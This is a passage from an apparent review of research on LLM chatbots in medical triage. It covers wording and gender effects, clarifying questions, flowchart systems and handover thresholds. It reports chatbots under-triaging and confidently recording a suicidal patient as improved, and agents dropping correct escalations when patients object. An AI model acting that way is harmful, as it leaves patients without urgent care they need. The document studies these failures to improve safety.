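The clinicians' verdict is also open to question, because it refers to *new* chest tightness, whereas the patient wrote "sometimes". If the tightness had followed the same pattern for years, a prompt appointment might have been better advice than an ambulance. The discrepancy may come from how Proniakin and colleagues built their cases. One LLM played the patient in a long conversation, and another then described the error and wrote a short message meant to provoke it again. The second LLM could easily have left out a detail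 about timing. Either way, the chatbot needed to ask when the tightness began, whether the patient had it at that moment, and whether it was coming on more often or with less effort.

MedMistake shows large differences between models. Of 36 test items on heart safety, GPT-5.2 passed 30, GPT-5 passed 19 and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 7. One item required the model to recognise a "tight chest" as a red flag for the heart, and both Claude models, both Gemini models, DeepSeek and Mistral Large failed it. MedMistake cannot show how common such errors are, because its cases were chosen for having been answered wrongly by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, no real patient wrote them, and an LLM marked the answers.

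A chatbot can also give unsafe advice when the patient's wording is clear. In another case that Mancoridis and Hitzig reprint, the patient said that seizures had gone from about once a month to once or twice a week. The chatbot called this a red flag but advised contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow", whereas the clinicians wanted contact the same day or a visit to an emergency department.

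### Changing the language and keeping the facts

Researchers test the effect of a patient's wording by rewriting a message without changing its clinical facts and comparing the chatbot's answers. They need this comparison because a single case cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of everything else in the message.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed each of 61 synthetic cancer cases and 147 posts from a Reddit health forum in nine ways. They used simple rules to add typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks or capitals, and an LLM to rewrite the text in an uncertain or a colourful (dramatic) tone, or to swap or remove the patient's gender. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine, each answered every version three times. The LLM that rewrote the texts then recorded whether each answer told the patient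 to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a clinical resource such as a test.

LLMs give varying answers to the same question, so the team repeated the original text and subtracted the variation this produced. The figures below are for advice about managing at home, in percentage points above that baseline, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Advice wrongly moved to self-care |
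|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |

The second column matters more for safety because it counts patients who needed care, in clinicians' judgement, but whom the model told to manage at home only after the wording changed. Colourful language led to the most such errors, which is troubling because frightened people often write that way. Typos mostly made the advice less stable without clearly shifting it in one direction, and their 1.8-point figure has a margin of plus or minus 1.6. Overall accuracy on these texts barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

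The team also ran simulated consultations based on 1,333 exam-style cases, where the models had to name the disease. Every alteration lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Capitals lowered it about as much as typos or a change of gender. This uniformity is a little suspicious, and may reflect something that all the altered versions had in common rather than what each change did to the meaning.

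All four models are now old. The smaller Llama 3 rewrote the texts and labelled the answers, and it was also one of the models tested. Gourabathina and colleagues checked samples of its work by hand, but a rewrite in a dramatic tone can still change how severe a symptom sounds. They claim only that answers change with the wording, not that a given change will always push advice in the same direction.

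Newer models may share the weakness, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues found more under-triage in free-text answers when they rewrote the emergency vignettes in a patient's own style. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that comments on the symptoms from a friend or relative in the vignette can also have an effect.

*From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a second benchmark, which covers rambling messages. The researchers had an LLM write 3,600 sets of three patient narratives, with the same symptoms in all three versions. One version was clear, one was moderately noisy, and one was very noisy, with hesitations, half-remembered dates and unrelated stories. They trained three language models on clear text to name the disease, then tested them on all three versions.

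| Version of the narrative | Flan-T5 | BERT | ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97.1% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Moderately noisy | 92.5% | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| Very noisy | 87.1% | 79.2% | 86.2% |

These results provide little evidence about current chatbots. The three models are small and of an older type, and they predictably did worse on a kind of text they had never seen in training. The noise also changed the clinical details as well as the language. In the psoriasis example that Mama and colleagues print, the clear version mentions sensitive skin and dented nails, while the noisiest one adds terrible itching, hives and the pollen season, which might make a doctor think of an allergy as well. The example still fairly represents how some patients write, and a chatbot has to separate the symptom from the story around it.

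### Changing only the patient's age and gender

A patient's wording also includes how they describe themselves. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (June 2026), Wong gave three models the same account of two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and seeing spots. The seven versions differed only in the last sentence, where the patient gave an age and, in six of them, a gender. Each model answered each version 30 times, for 630 answers in all, and had to choose between an emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The table gives the share of answers in which the models chose the emergency room.

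| Stated patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At 25, the gap is very large for Claude and GPT. It is weaker for Gemini, with a p-value of 0.011, although the abstract gives "p < 0.001" for all three. At 38, the gap remains statistically significant only for Gemini, and at 65 it disappears.

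Wong's explanation is that the models settle on a diagnosis first and base the urgency on it. The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. A well-known cause is idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which has no identifiable trigger and which outpatient clinics usually manage. It mostly affects women of childbearing age and is five to nine times as common in women as in men. In men, the models gave more weight to a tumour or other mass, which calls for an urgent scan. Wong argues that the suspected cause should not affect urgency, because the pressure can permanently damage eyesight in either case.

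That account fits Claude's answers about 25-year-olds well, but it fits the other results less well. Claude gave most 38-year-old women the same diagnosis and still sent all of them to the emergency room. Gemini mentioned a possible mass in 87% of its answers to young women but sent none of them there. The evidence for the gap is therefore stronger than the evidence for its cause.

The test covers one set of symptoms, and the models had to answer without asking any questions first. Many of the "doctor's appointment" answers also called for urgent assessment, so the three-way choice exaggerates the difference in what a patient would have read. No clinicians answered the same messages, so the test cannot show whether the men or the women got the better advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of sex in their much broader set of vignettes, but an effect that appears only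 when a disease is strongly linked to young women could easily disappear in an average over 21 areas of medicine.

Hiding the patient's gender would not be a simple fix. When no gender was stated, Claude and GPT sent every 38-year-old to the emergency room, while Gemini sent 16.7%. When Gourabathina and colleagues removed gender from their texts, advice about managing at home changed in 7.4% more answers than at baseline. Clinicians also need to know the patient's gender, for instance to consider pregnancy.

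### Dialect, second languages and low health literacy

There is least evidence about the patients whom chatbots seem most likely to misunderstand. Gourabathina and colleagues use typos to represent people with limited English, but second-language speakers often make other kinds of mistakes. They may write "I have pain since two days", which is clear, or spell "constipated" correctly when they mean something else. None of the experiments above used a real dialect or a translated message. Gourabathina and colleagues cite work in which LLMs linked African American English to racial stereotypes, which is a reason to test medical advice for the same problem.

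Emergency calls suggest that a list of lay phrases from one country could fail in another even if every phrase is translated perfectly. Kirby and colleagues report that callers described the patient as blue or purple in 16.5% of cardiac arrests in a Dutch study, and a Finnish study found a similar share. Researchers in Iran dropped "turning blue" from their checklist because callers rarely mentioned it. People in different places may notice different signs, or think different signs worth reporting.

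Misspelling is about the only feature of low health literacy that these tests imitate. A patient who does not know that a heart drug is relevant to chest tightness may never mention it, and no analysis of the wording will reveal that they take it.

### What chatbots understand correctly

LLMs can still interpret symptoms described in everyday language. Their training text includes health forums and question-and-answer sites, where people describe symptoms in their own words and others reply in medical terms. Mama and colleagues describe a patient whose arms felt like "pins and needles". ChatGPT translated this into paraesthesia, the clinical term for tingling, before suggesting causes. They also note that such models often interpret "sugar is high" as probably meaning raised blood glucose. They do not measure how often such translations succeed.

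The experiments also support a fairly generous view of chatbots, because in the tests by Gourabathina and colleagues most advice stayed the same after most changes to the patient's message, even with models that have since been replaced. In the chest-tightness case, the chatbot interpreted every word correctly but based its answer on the wrong fact, so a better medical dictionary would not have helped.

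Common phrases with one usual meaning are therefore probably a minor risk with current models. More serious errors seem likely when a phrase has two common meanings that differ in urgency, or when the patient has already given a harmless explanation for their symptoms.

### Remedies

Designers can have the agent tell the patient what it has understood before it acts. For the woman whose hand "keeps going to sleep", the agent might write, "I understand that you can't feel your hand properly. Is that right?" If it had taken her to mean tiredness, its message would show the mistake and she could correct it. The method fails if the agent repeats the patient's ambiguous word, because a patient who said her hand was numb will agree when asked "So your hand is numb?", whatever she meant by "numb". Agreement is also weak evidence from someone who is frightened, polite or unsure of the language. The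 callers in Western Australia who contradicted themselves about whether the patient was breathing show the risk of relying on a single "yes".

The agent can avoid part of this problem by asking in plain terms whether the hand tingles, has lost feeling, or is weak enough to drop a cup. The patient can check each of these, and each points to a different level of danger. Kirby and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of 2.33 million emergency calls in the United Kingdom that gives some support for more specific questions. Dispatchers recognised more cardiac arrests among patients reported as having seizures once their protocol included asking whether the breathing was regular. But a short list can also push patients into the nearest wrong answer, as the old yes-or-no symptom checkers did, so it needs a "none of these" option and space to explain.

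Having a model check its own interpretation may not be a safe substitute for asking the patient, who alone knows what she meant. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how consistently ten models applied a concept when producing an answer and then judging it. The more consistent models reproduced more of the MedMistake errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because the link holds between models but not within any one of them, and it weakens considerably without one of the twelve tests. Still, a model that misread "sleep" may well approve the same reading when it checks its answer.

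The order of the questions also matters. Wong recommends judging urgency separately from the likely diagnosis, as nurse protocols do by starting with the most dangerous possibility. An agent built this way would have asked the patient with heart disease about the tightness before discussing anxiety.

Keeping the patient's own words in the record gives the clinician a chance to notice the chatbot's mistake, although it does not improve the advice the patient gets that evening. An entry such as "hand 'keeps going to sleep' since this morning; recorded as fatigue" lets a doctor see at a glance that the interpretation does not match the phrase. The quotation should be short and limited to the main symptoms, because clinicians are unlikely to read a full transcript. It also needs a neutral label such as "patient's words", because quotation marks in a medical record can look like disbelief.

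None of the experiments in this section tested these remedies in a chatbot. The argument for them is based on emergency dispatch and on how the errors arise. They take little effort, though, and a trial could hold the clinical facts fixed, as these experiments did, but use real patients' wording.

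## Do chatbots ask for missing information before they advise?

Chatbots usually don't ask for missing information unless a developer has built them to. A patient's message can be clear and still leave out the fact that decides how urgent the case is. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes underspecified requests, which have a single meaning but lack information needed to answer them, from ambiguous ones, which have more than one meaning. "I feel dizzy" is underspecified, so a chatbot that understands the message still has to ask for more information.

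### Why a conversation is harder than a finished record

When a model is given a vignette or a hospital record, someone has already taken the history, chosen the relevant facts and decided when to stop asking questions. The model only has to name a level of urgency. In a conversation, it has to choose at every turn between asking, reassuring, referring the patient to a clinician and escalating, and the next message may change the right choice. In one case from CARE-Bench, a benchmark Hua and colleagues released in August 2026, a woman reports abdominal pain, back pain and frequent urination. Her second message adds that a clinic found blood in her urine and that she feels faint whenever she stands up, which means she now needs care the same day.

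A chatbot can do harm by advising too late or too early. Questions waste minutes for somebody who is having a heart attack. Advice that comes too early can end the conversation, because a man who has just read that he should rest and drink water has little reason to mention his weak arm.

A chatbot can also give advice and ask questions in the same reply, as ChatGPT-5.5 did in the response to "I feel dizzy" that Hua and colleagues recorded. Its self-care advice, emergency warnings and questions are each sensible alone, but together they leave the user unsure what to do first. Anyone having a first dizzy spell could read the advice to call 911 if the dizziness is "new/severe" as an instruction to call now. The reply warns against standing unsupported but ends by asking whether the user can walk steadily, and a literal-minded reader might get up to check. Someone who feels ill may also stop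 reading before reaching the questions.

### What CARE-Bench found

Hua and colleagues built 500 cases from online consultations, mock primary-care visits and patient messages to which clinicians had written follow-up questions. The model being tested receives each patient's information in one to three stages. It replies in free text at each stage, and GPT-5.5 codes the reply as one of four actions: asking for information, advising self-care, recommending non-urgent care or recommending urgent care.

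The team tested 11 models on 123 of the cases, which had 269 stages in total. Each model answered once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of separate scores for the four actions. Each action's score combines how often the model chose that action when it was correct with how often the action was correct when the model chose it. Macro-F1 ranged from 31.2 to 50.4 without the instruction and from 46.9 to 63.4 with it. Ten of the 11 models scored higher with the instruction, but even the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the correct action at 63.9% of stages.

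The averages for each action show where the models failed.

| Correct action | Stages | Chosen without the instruction | Chosen with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | 74 | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 49 | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent care | 95 | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 51 | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The models were much better at recognising emergencies than missing information. When they should have asked for more information, their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment, which they did in 282 of 814 replies without the instruction and in 338 with it. The instruction made them ask more often, but also refer patients too early more often, mostly in place of self-care advice.

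A model's overall score could also improve while it missed more emergencies. With the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 18.9 points, but the share of urgent stages at which it failed to recommend urgent care rose from 15.7% to 23.5%. For Gemini Flash Lite, that share rose from 5.9% to 19.6%. These increases represent only four and seven extra misses, but failing to recommend urgent care is the worst kind of miss. The trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms appeared again with GPT-5.5. With the instruction, it missed only 9.8% of urgent stages but recommended professional care at 56.9% of the stages that called for a question or for self-care.

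The 33.5% figure depends on a debatable answer key. In the full set, "ask" was the correct action at 286 stages, but only one of those labels came from a direct recommendation by the original clinician. The team assigned the other 285 because it judged that a necessary fact was missing. A different doctor might have booked an appointment and asked the questions there, which is roughly what many of the models proposed.

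GPT-5.5 drafted, reviewed and revised the cases, coded the replies, and was also one of the 11 models tested. A doctoral student in public health screened the cases it flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. GPT-5.5 scored only 50.3 with the instruction, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself. Two people checked its coding of 120 replies. One agreed with 95% of the codes and the other with 85%. The coding was least certain for replies that mixed questions with mild advice, such as the reply about dizziness.

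Replies also had a cap of 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words. Hua and colleagues estimate that the cap may have affected 14.3% of replies without the instruction and 4.0% with it. The cap could cut off questions that a chatbot leaves until the end, so the 33.5% is probably more trustworthy than the 19.0%.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people in the United States put their own health questions to an ordinary chatbot, and it asked them nothing in 90.1% of its first replies. Many of their questions may have needed no clarification, so this figure is not an error rate. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the tendency not to ask in CARE-Bench comes only from how the team built the cases.

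### When a nurse has already asked the questions

In CARE-Bench, models never receive answers to their questions, so the benchmark cannot show whether asking more would help. That also depends on how well a model uses the answers, which Srirag, Zhao and colleagues tested in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (September 2026). They gave six models conversations in which an emergency nurse questions a patient, so the models only had to judge the urgency on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

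The team had LLMs turn 425 real emergency-department records into conversations. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations. Each model first judged the complete records, then judged each conversation at five points, starting after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and ending with the whole conversation.

The score is quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the correct levels beyond chance and penalises large errors far more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

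| Model | Complete record | Simulated, first four turns | Simulated, whole conversation | Clinician-written, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

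In the simulated conversations, no model clearly improved after the nurse moved on from the chief complaint to ask about history, medication and vital signs, and both Qwen models got significantly worse.

Three clinicians judged 50 of the simulated conversations under conditions similar to the models'. At each point, both the clinicians and the models could settle on a level or wait for more information. Most models usually settled a quarter or half of the way through the turns after the chief complaint, while the clinicians tended to wait longer. The clinicians' kappas ranged from 0.887 to 0.943 (the abstract gives 0.929 as the highest). The best model, Gemma 4 31B, had a kappa of 0.295.

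The models did no better when they had to read to the end, so stopping early does not explain this gap. Claude and GPT also noticed danger signs, agreeing on an average of 3.8 red flags in the later turns of the most urgent simulated cases, compared with 1.8 for the least urgent. But as the conversation went on, the four models whose probabilities the team could inspect gave the correct level a lower probability. All six models mostly chose levels 2 and 3 and under-triaged the most urgent patients. Switching on reasoning modes, asking for a step-by-step plan or taking a majority vote of five answers rarely helped and often made agreement worse.

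Srirag and colleagues conclude that the chief complaint determines the models' judgement, but their evidence is mixed. Deleting the first four turns lowered kappa at that point by up to 0.21, while deleting stretches of the later conversation made very little difference. By the end of the conversation, however, the loss from deleting the opening had shrunk to at most 0.09, and for three of the six models it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models may have inferred the complaint from later turns. A more direct test would replace the opening with a misleadingly harmless complaint and leave every later fact in place. So far, the evidence that the models fail to use later answers is stronger than the evidence that the opening causes this failure.

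### Can simulated conversations support that conclusion?

Clinicians chose the correct level nearly every time from the same text the models read. Any facts the LLM left out when it turned records into conversations therefore can't be the main explanation for the models' results.

The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high, however. One of the three had two years of experience in emergency departments, another had one year and the third had three months. Yet they agreed almost perfectly with the triage levels that other staff had assigned to real patients, even though trained triage nurses make mistakes on real cases. The simulated patients may have made their condition plainer than real ones do. If so, the models' failure is more striking, but the clinicians' lead would probably shrink with real patients.

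The models did considerably better on the conversations written by clinicians, which are a better guide to the size of the problem. The models' kappas of 0.48 to 0.63 are not far below their scores on complete records, although the cases are different. Much of the apparent fall from record to dialogue could therefore come from the artificial text. Scores did not clearly improve in later turns here either, but 50 conversations are too few to be sure. For GPT-5.5, the change from the first point to the last could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.29 to a rise of 0.19. No clinicians judged this set for comparison.

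The claim that models make poor use of later evidence is well supported for simulated conversations and plausible for real ones, but the gap between 0.295 and 0.9 is probably exaggerated. Even if the gap is smaller, developers should not expect better triage just from making a chatbot ask more questions.

### Questions that separate competing diagnoses

An early study, *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), gave Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now long out of date, only a patient's age, gender and chief complaint. A simulated patient would reveal the rest of the record in answer to questions. The models never asked any unless they were given an explicit option to do so. With that option, their accuracy fell by 11.3% compared with answering at once from the same initial information.

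Li and colleagues got better results by having the model judge, as a separate step, whether it had enough information to answer. Before each turn, the model explained its reasoning and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It did this several times, and the system averaged the ratings and allowed an answer only if the average was high enough. Otherwise the model asked one more question. This raised accuracy by 22.3%, though it was still 10.3% below what the models achieved with the full record.

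The choice of questions matters as well as the number. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), longer interviews barely improved diagnosis compared with a short exchange, because the models mostly kept asking the same kind of unhelpful question. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) reports that models often moved on from an unclear answer without trying to clarify it.

The system in *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) lists possible diagnoses with a probability for each and drafts several questions. It estimates how much each question would reduce its uncertainty and asks the most informative one. After the patient replies, it updates the probabilities and repeats the process. It measures uncertainty as entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the diagnoses, where *p* is the probability of each. Entropy is high when several diagnoses are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. MedClarify adjusts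 this measure so that uncertainty between closely related diseases counts less than uncertainty between unrelated ones.

MedClarify ran on Llama 3.3 70B and questioned simulated patients in 469 cases. When it started with almost no information, it named the right diagnosis 26.9 percentage points more often than a model that answered straight away. Most of that gain came from asking questions at all, since MedClarify was only 5.7 points better than a version that chose its questions informally. With the newer GPT-5.1, the advantage on one of the three sets of cases was 2.3 points, or about three patients out of 129.

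In one printed example, a 50-year-old man has had severe pain low in his chest for an hour. The informal questioner asked mostly about his heart and lungs and concluded that he had a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had been drinking, and correctly identified acute pancreatitis. The difference matters little for triage, because either diagnosis should send him to hospital.

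The question that removes the most uncertainty about a diagnosis can be the wrong one to ask first. Suppose a dizzy patient has a 48% chance of dehydration, a 48% chance of an inner-ear problem and a 4% chance of a stroke, and that only the inner-ear problem makes the room spin and only the stroke weakens an arm. Asking about spinning removes about 1 bit of uncertainty, and asking about the arm removes about 0.24. A system that chooses questions by this measure would ask about spinning first, but a triage nurse would ask about the arm. A triage system would need to weight each diagnosis by the harm of missing it, or ask about red flags before it starts calculating.

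Wong and colleagues did not assess whether their questions were safe or clinically appropriate. Their simulated patients also gave clear yes-or-no answers, which the researchers acknowledge may make the system look better than it is.

### Following a flowchart

Another remedy is to have flowcharts, rather than the model, determine which question comes next. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, a chatbot built around 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's 2011 family medical guide. One component matches the patient's opening statement to a chart, a second classifies each reply as yes, no, uncertain or off-topic, and a third puts the chart's next question into friendly language. The system moves to the next box only after a definite answer, and clinicians can later see which path it took.

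This works much like a nurse's protocol. Every answer in a flowchart determines the next step, which addresses the weakness Srirag and colleagues found, where a model that reads a whole conversation can ignore one of the answers.

TriageMD, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, chose the right chart for 84.66% of 2,000 opening statements, and its search placed the right chart in the top three results for 95.29%. It handled 99.10% of 37,200 patient replies acceptably, counting cases where it held back and asked again. It confidently misread 1.89% of very short replies, such as "Nope", compared with 0.35% of longer ones.

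Small errors add up over a conversation. If a chart had eight questions and the errors were independent, the system would get through all eight without a mistake about 93% of the time, or about 79% after allowing for errors in choosing the chart. Not every mistake would change the advice, since the charts for chest pain and breathlessness probably both catch a heart attack. But TriageMD still depends on the chief complaint, though in a different way, because it chooses the chart from the patient's first statement and has no way to notice if that chart is wrong.

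The percentages are also likely to be optimistic. LLMs wrote all the patient statements, basing the opening ones on the names and descriptions of the charts the system had to find. Liu and colleagues tested whether the chatbot followed the charts correctly, not whether its final advice suited the patient. Still, a health service can inspect and correct a flowchart before any patient uses it, which it cannot do with a model's tendencies.

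### Training models to ask

Developers can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model holds many practice conversations and a scoring system rewards the better ones. If the only reward is for a correct final diagnosis, the model learns little about which of its questions helped. *ALFA* (2025) addresses this by training a model specifically to write good questions. It tests the model inside MediQ and leaves the parts that decide when to stop and what to answer unchanged. In a simulation, the developer knows everything about the patient, so *PCQC* (2026) can compare what each possible question would have revealed, including questions the model did not ask, and reward the useful ones during training.

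In *ResidencyRL* (2026), training of this kind lengthened the typical interview from 18 turns to 23 as the model learned to take a fuller history before giving a diagnosis, and its diagnoses improved. The most relevant result for safety comes from *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), in which training more than halved the under-triage of acute risks, to 12.9%. The researchers designed the 256 test presentations to be difficult, so 12.9% is not the rate to expect among ordinary patients. Some of the gains carried over to interviews in which psychiatrists played the patient, which is better evidence than simulation alone. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the system needs outside safeguards and supervision by clinicians before anyone tests it on real patients.

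Real patients can get bored, frightened or called away during a longer interview, and simulations don't capture this. A triage agent therefore needs a rule for when to stop asking questions, and a sensible one is to stop when no likely answer would change the advice. Someone with crushing chest pain and a cold sweat needs an ambulance whatever their family history. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) reports that few evaluations test whether models can judge when to stop.

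Real people seem to tolerate questions if they also get an answer, so developers have less reason to avoid asking them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* also tested a chatbot that showed its answer in one column and its questions in another, so that users could easily see both. It asked at least one question in about 96% of its first replies, and participants preferred it to the ordinary chatbot. Their preference does not show that the advice was safer.

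## When should a chatbot hand the patient to a human?

Asking good questions helps only if the chatbot acts on the answers, which for some patients means handing over to a human. Designers use five main triggers for handover: fixed rules about red flags, a separate model that rates urgency or suicide risk, the chatbot's own uncertainty, limits on which patients it may advise, and a request from the patient. All five depend at least partly on what the patient writes, so wording can cause a missed handover or an unnecessary one, as these invented messages illustrate.

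| Trigger | Message it may miss | Message that may set it off needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule for "chest pain" | "There's a tight belt round my ribs" | "No chest pain since the operation" |
| Suicide-risk model | "I've sorted out who gets the dog" | "This cough is killing me" |
| Chatbot's own uncertainty | "It's just my anxiety again" | A long list of minor, unrelated complaints |
| Limit on advice in pregnancy | "My period's three weeks late and my side hurts" | "I caught this cold from my pregnant sister" |
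| Patient's request | "I don't want to bother anyone" | "Can someone ring me about my bill?" |

### What each trigger catches and misses

A fixed rule looks for certain words and bypasses the model when it finds them. It gives the same result every time, and clinicians can read and correct it, but it can miss danger signs described in other words. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule that recognised all ten danger-sign phrases on a test list but none of ten paraphrases. It caught "shortness of breath" but not "dyspnea". They chose paraphrases that avoided the rule's vocabulary, so the rule would catch some real patients' wording. Their rules also raised false alarms over "no blisters" and past suicidal thoughts, and one found "arm" and "numb" inside "pharmacy, lot number". A program that compared meanings instead of exact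 words recognised nine of the ten paraphrases, but the team did not test it on harmless messages, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

An advantage of a separate model is that it has only one job. Polaris, a telephone agent from the company Hippocratic AI, uses more than thirty models to supervise the one talking to the patient. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's own figures for the escalation error rate, which was 7.4% for the main model alone and 0.07% for the full system.

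A model that also sees the patient's record can catch dangers that the patient's message does not reveal. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) describes a simulation with 368 outpatients, 120 of whom had mild symptoms but a worrying history. The model raised the urgency for 118 of these 120 and identified 12 of the 13 critical patients. The one it missed had white discharge with itching and burning, which sounds more like thrush than an emergency, so the label may be wrong. However, the model under-triaged 24.6% of the patients without a relevant history. A separate model can also react to irrelevant details. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when a vignette included normal blood results, which is a reason to test for this problem.

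Handing over only when the chatbot is uncertain cannot catch mistakes it makes confidently. In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues turned 40 healthcare scenarios into 400 test cases. In some cases, information was missing, outdated or contradictory, or a danger sign arrived late. Five small open models had to answer, ask a question, decline or escalate, and state their confidence. Average confidence was between 83% and 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. A handover rule based only on confidence changed none of the models' decisions. In one case, a patient disclosed active suicidal thoughts after a visit, and the smallest model still wrote a note recording improvement, with 90% confidence.

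Even when told in the prompt that missed escalations were worse than unnecessary ones, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. They often identified the danger but took a milder action. Llama 3.2 asked a question in 70% of the cases that required escalation and escalated in only 10%. The warning also made Gemma 3 less likely to escalate, because it asked more questions instead. One author set all the correct answers without clinician review, and the models are far smaller than leading commercial ones, so the rates do not apply to current chatbots. But the results suggest that asking more questions does not always make a chatbot safer.

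Under a scope limit, the chatbot hands over every patient in a group, such as pregnant women, children or people in a mental health crisis, however mild their symptoms sound. Such limits make sense where mistakes are especially harmful or evidence is thin. They fail if, for example, a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, so the chatbot has to ask. They also send staff many harmless cases. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes limits by specialty for Healink, a Chinese system that answers patients' follow-up questions. Physicians would approve answers about cancer and surgery before patients saw them, and the system would give no clinical advice about skin problems, which a doctor usually needs to see. Yet obstetrics and paediatrics are in the group with the most autonomy, because Guan and colleagues grouped specialties by how much of a reference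 answer the system covered. That is a poor guide to how dangerous the system's omissions are.

A chatbot should hand the patient to a human when the patient asks, because the patient may have a worry that the model has not detected and the service has little reason to refuse. This does not help people who are confused, too ill to ask or afraid of being a nuisance. Some patients also resist a handover. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that the weakest agents sometimes abandoned a correct escalation when the patient pushed back. Patients may decline care, but their reluctance does not make the symptoms less urgent, so an agent should not lower its assessment of the danger when they object.

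### The threshold for handing over

Some of these triggers produce a probability, and the designer has to decide how high it must be before the patient goes to a human. Suppose a review costs *R*, missing a serious condition costs *M*, and the patient has a serious condition with probability *p*. Suppose also that a review would always prevent the harm. Handing over then costs *R*, whereas leaving the patient with the chatbot costs *p* × *M* on average. Handing over is better when

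*p* × *M* > *R*, or *p* > *R* / *M*.

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a clinician review, the threshold for handing over a patient is a risk of 1/50, or 2%. For 1,000 patients who each have a 3% risk, the reviews count as 1,000 units of harm and prevent 30 misses, which would count as 1,500. If each patient's risk is 1%, the same reviews prevent only 10 misses, or 500 units.

Deciding how much worse a missed escalation is than an unnecessary one is a value judgement, and the answer should be different for a possible heart attack and a possible ear infection. Zheng and colleagues counted a missed escalation as five times as bad as an unnecessary one and gave credit for correct decisions, which gives a 25% probability threshold for escalation. Under that rule, a patient with a 20% chance of a heart attack would stay with the chatbot. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that the ratio reflects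 clinical harm.

If a review prevents only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 4%. A review that comes too late prevents little harm, so the better response is often to get patients help faster rather than hand over fewer of them.

The rule also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 of the patients to whom the system gives a 2% risk really have a serious condition. If it gives 1% to patients whose true risk is 5%, it hands none of them to a clinician. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy ranged from 10 to 54 percentage points. Those figures concern confidence in a decision, not the probability of disease, but an error of even 10 points in that probability would make a 2% threshold meaningless. Checking calibration at such low risks takes many patients, because even among 300 people,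 a 1% risk would produce only about three serious cases and a 3% risk about nine.

Limited staff cause a separate problem. In the clinics that Guan and colleagues studied, physicians answered 40 to 60 follow-up inquiries per shift. Suppose a chatbot rates 150 patients a day above the clinic's 2% risk threshold, but staff can review only 50. Each review now delays someone else's, so the burden it imposes is no longer fixed. If staff take the riskiest patients first, the real threshold becomes the risk of the fiftieth patient, which might be 6%. The other 100 are left with only the chatbot, even though their risk exceeds the clinic's own limit. Reviewing patients in order of arrival could be worse, because a patient with a 40% risk might wait behind dozens with 3%. The clinic needs more reviewers or somewhere else to send patients, and it should not quietly raise the threshold to match its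 staffing.

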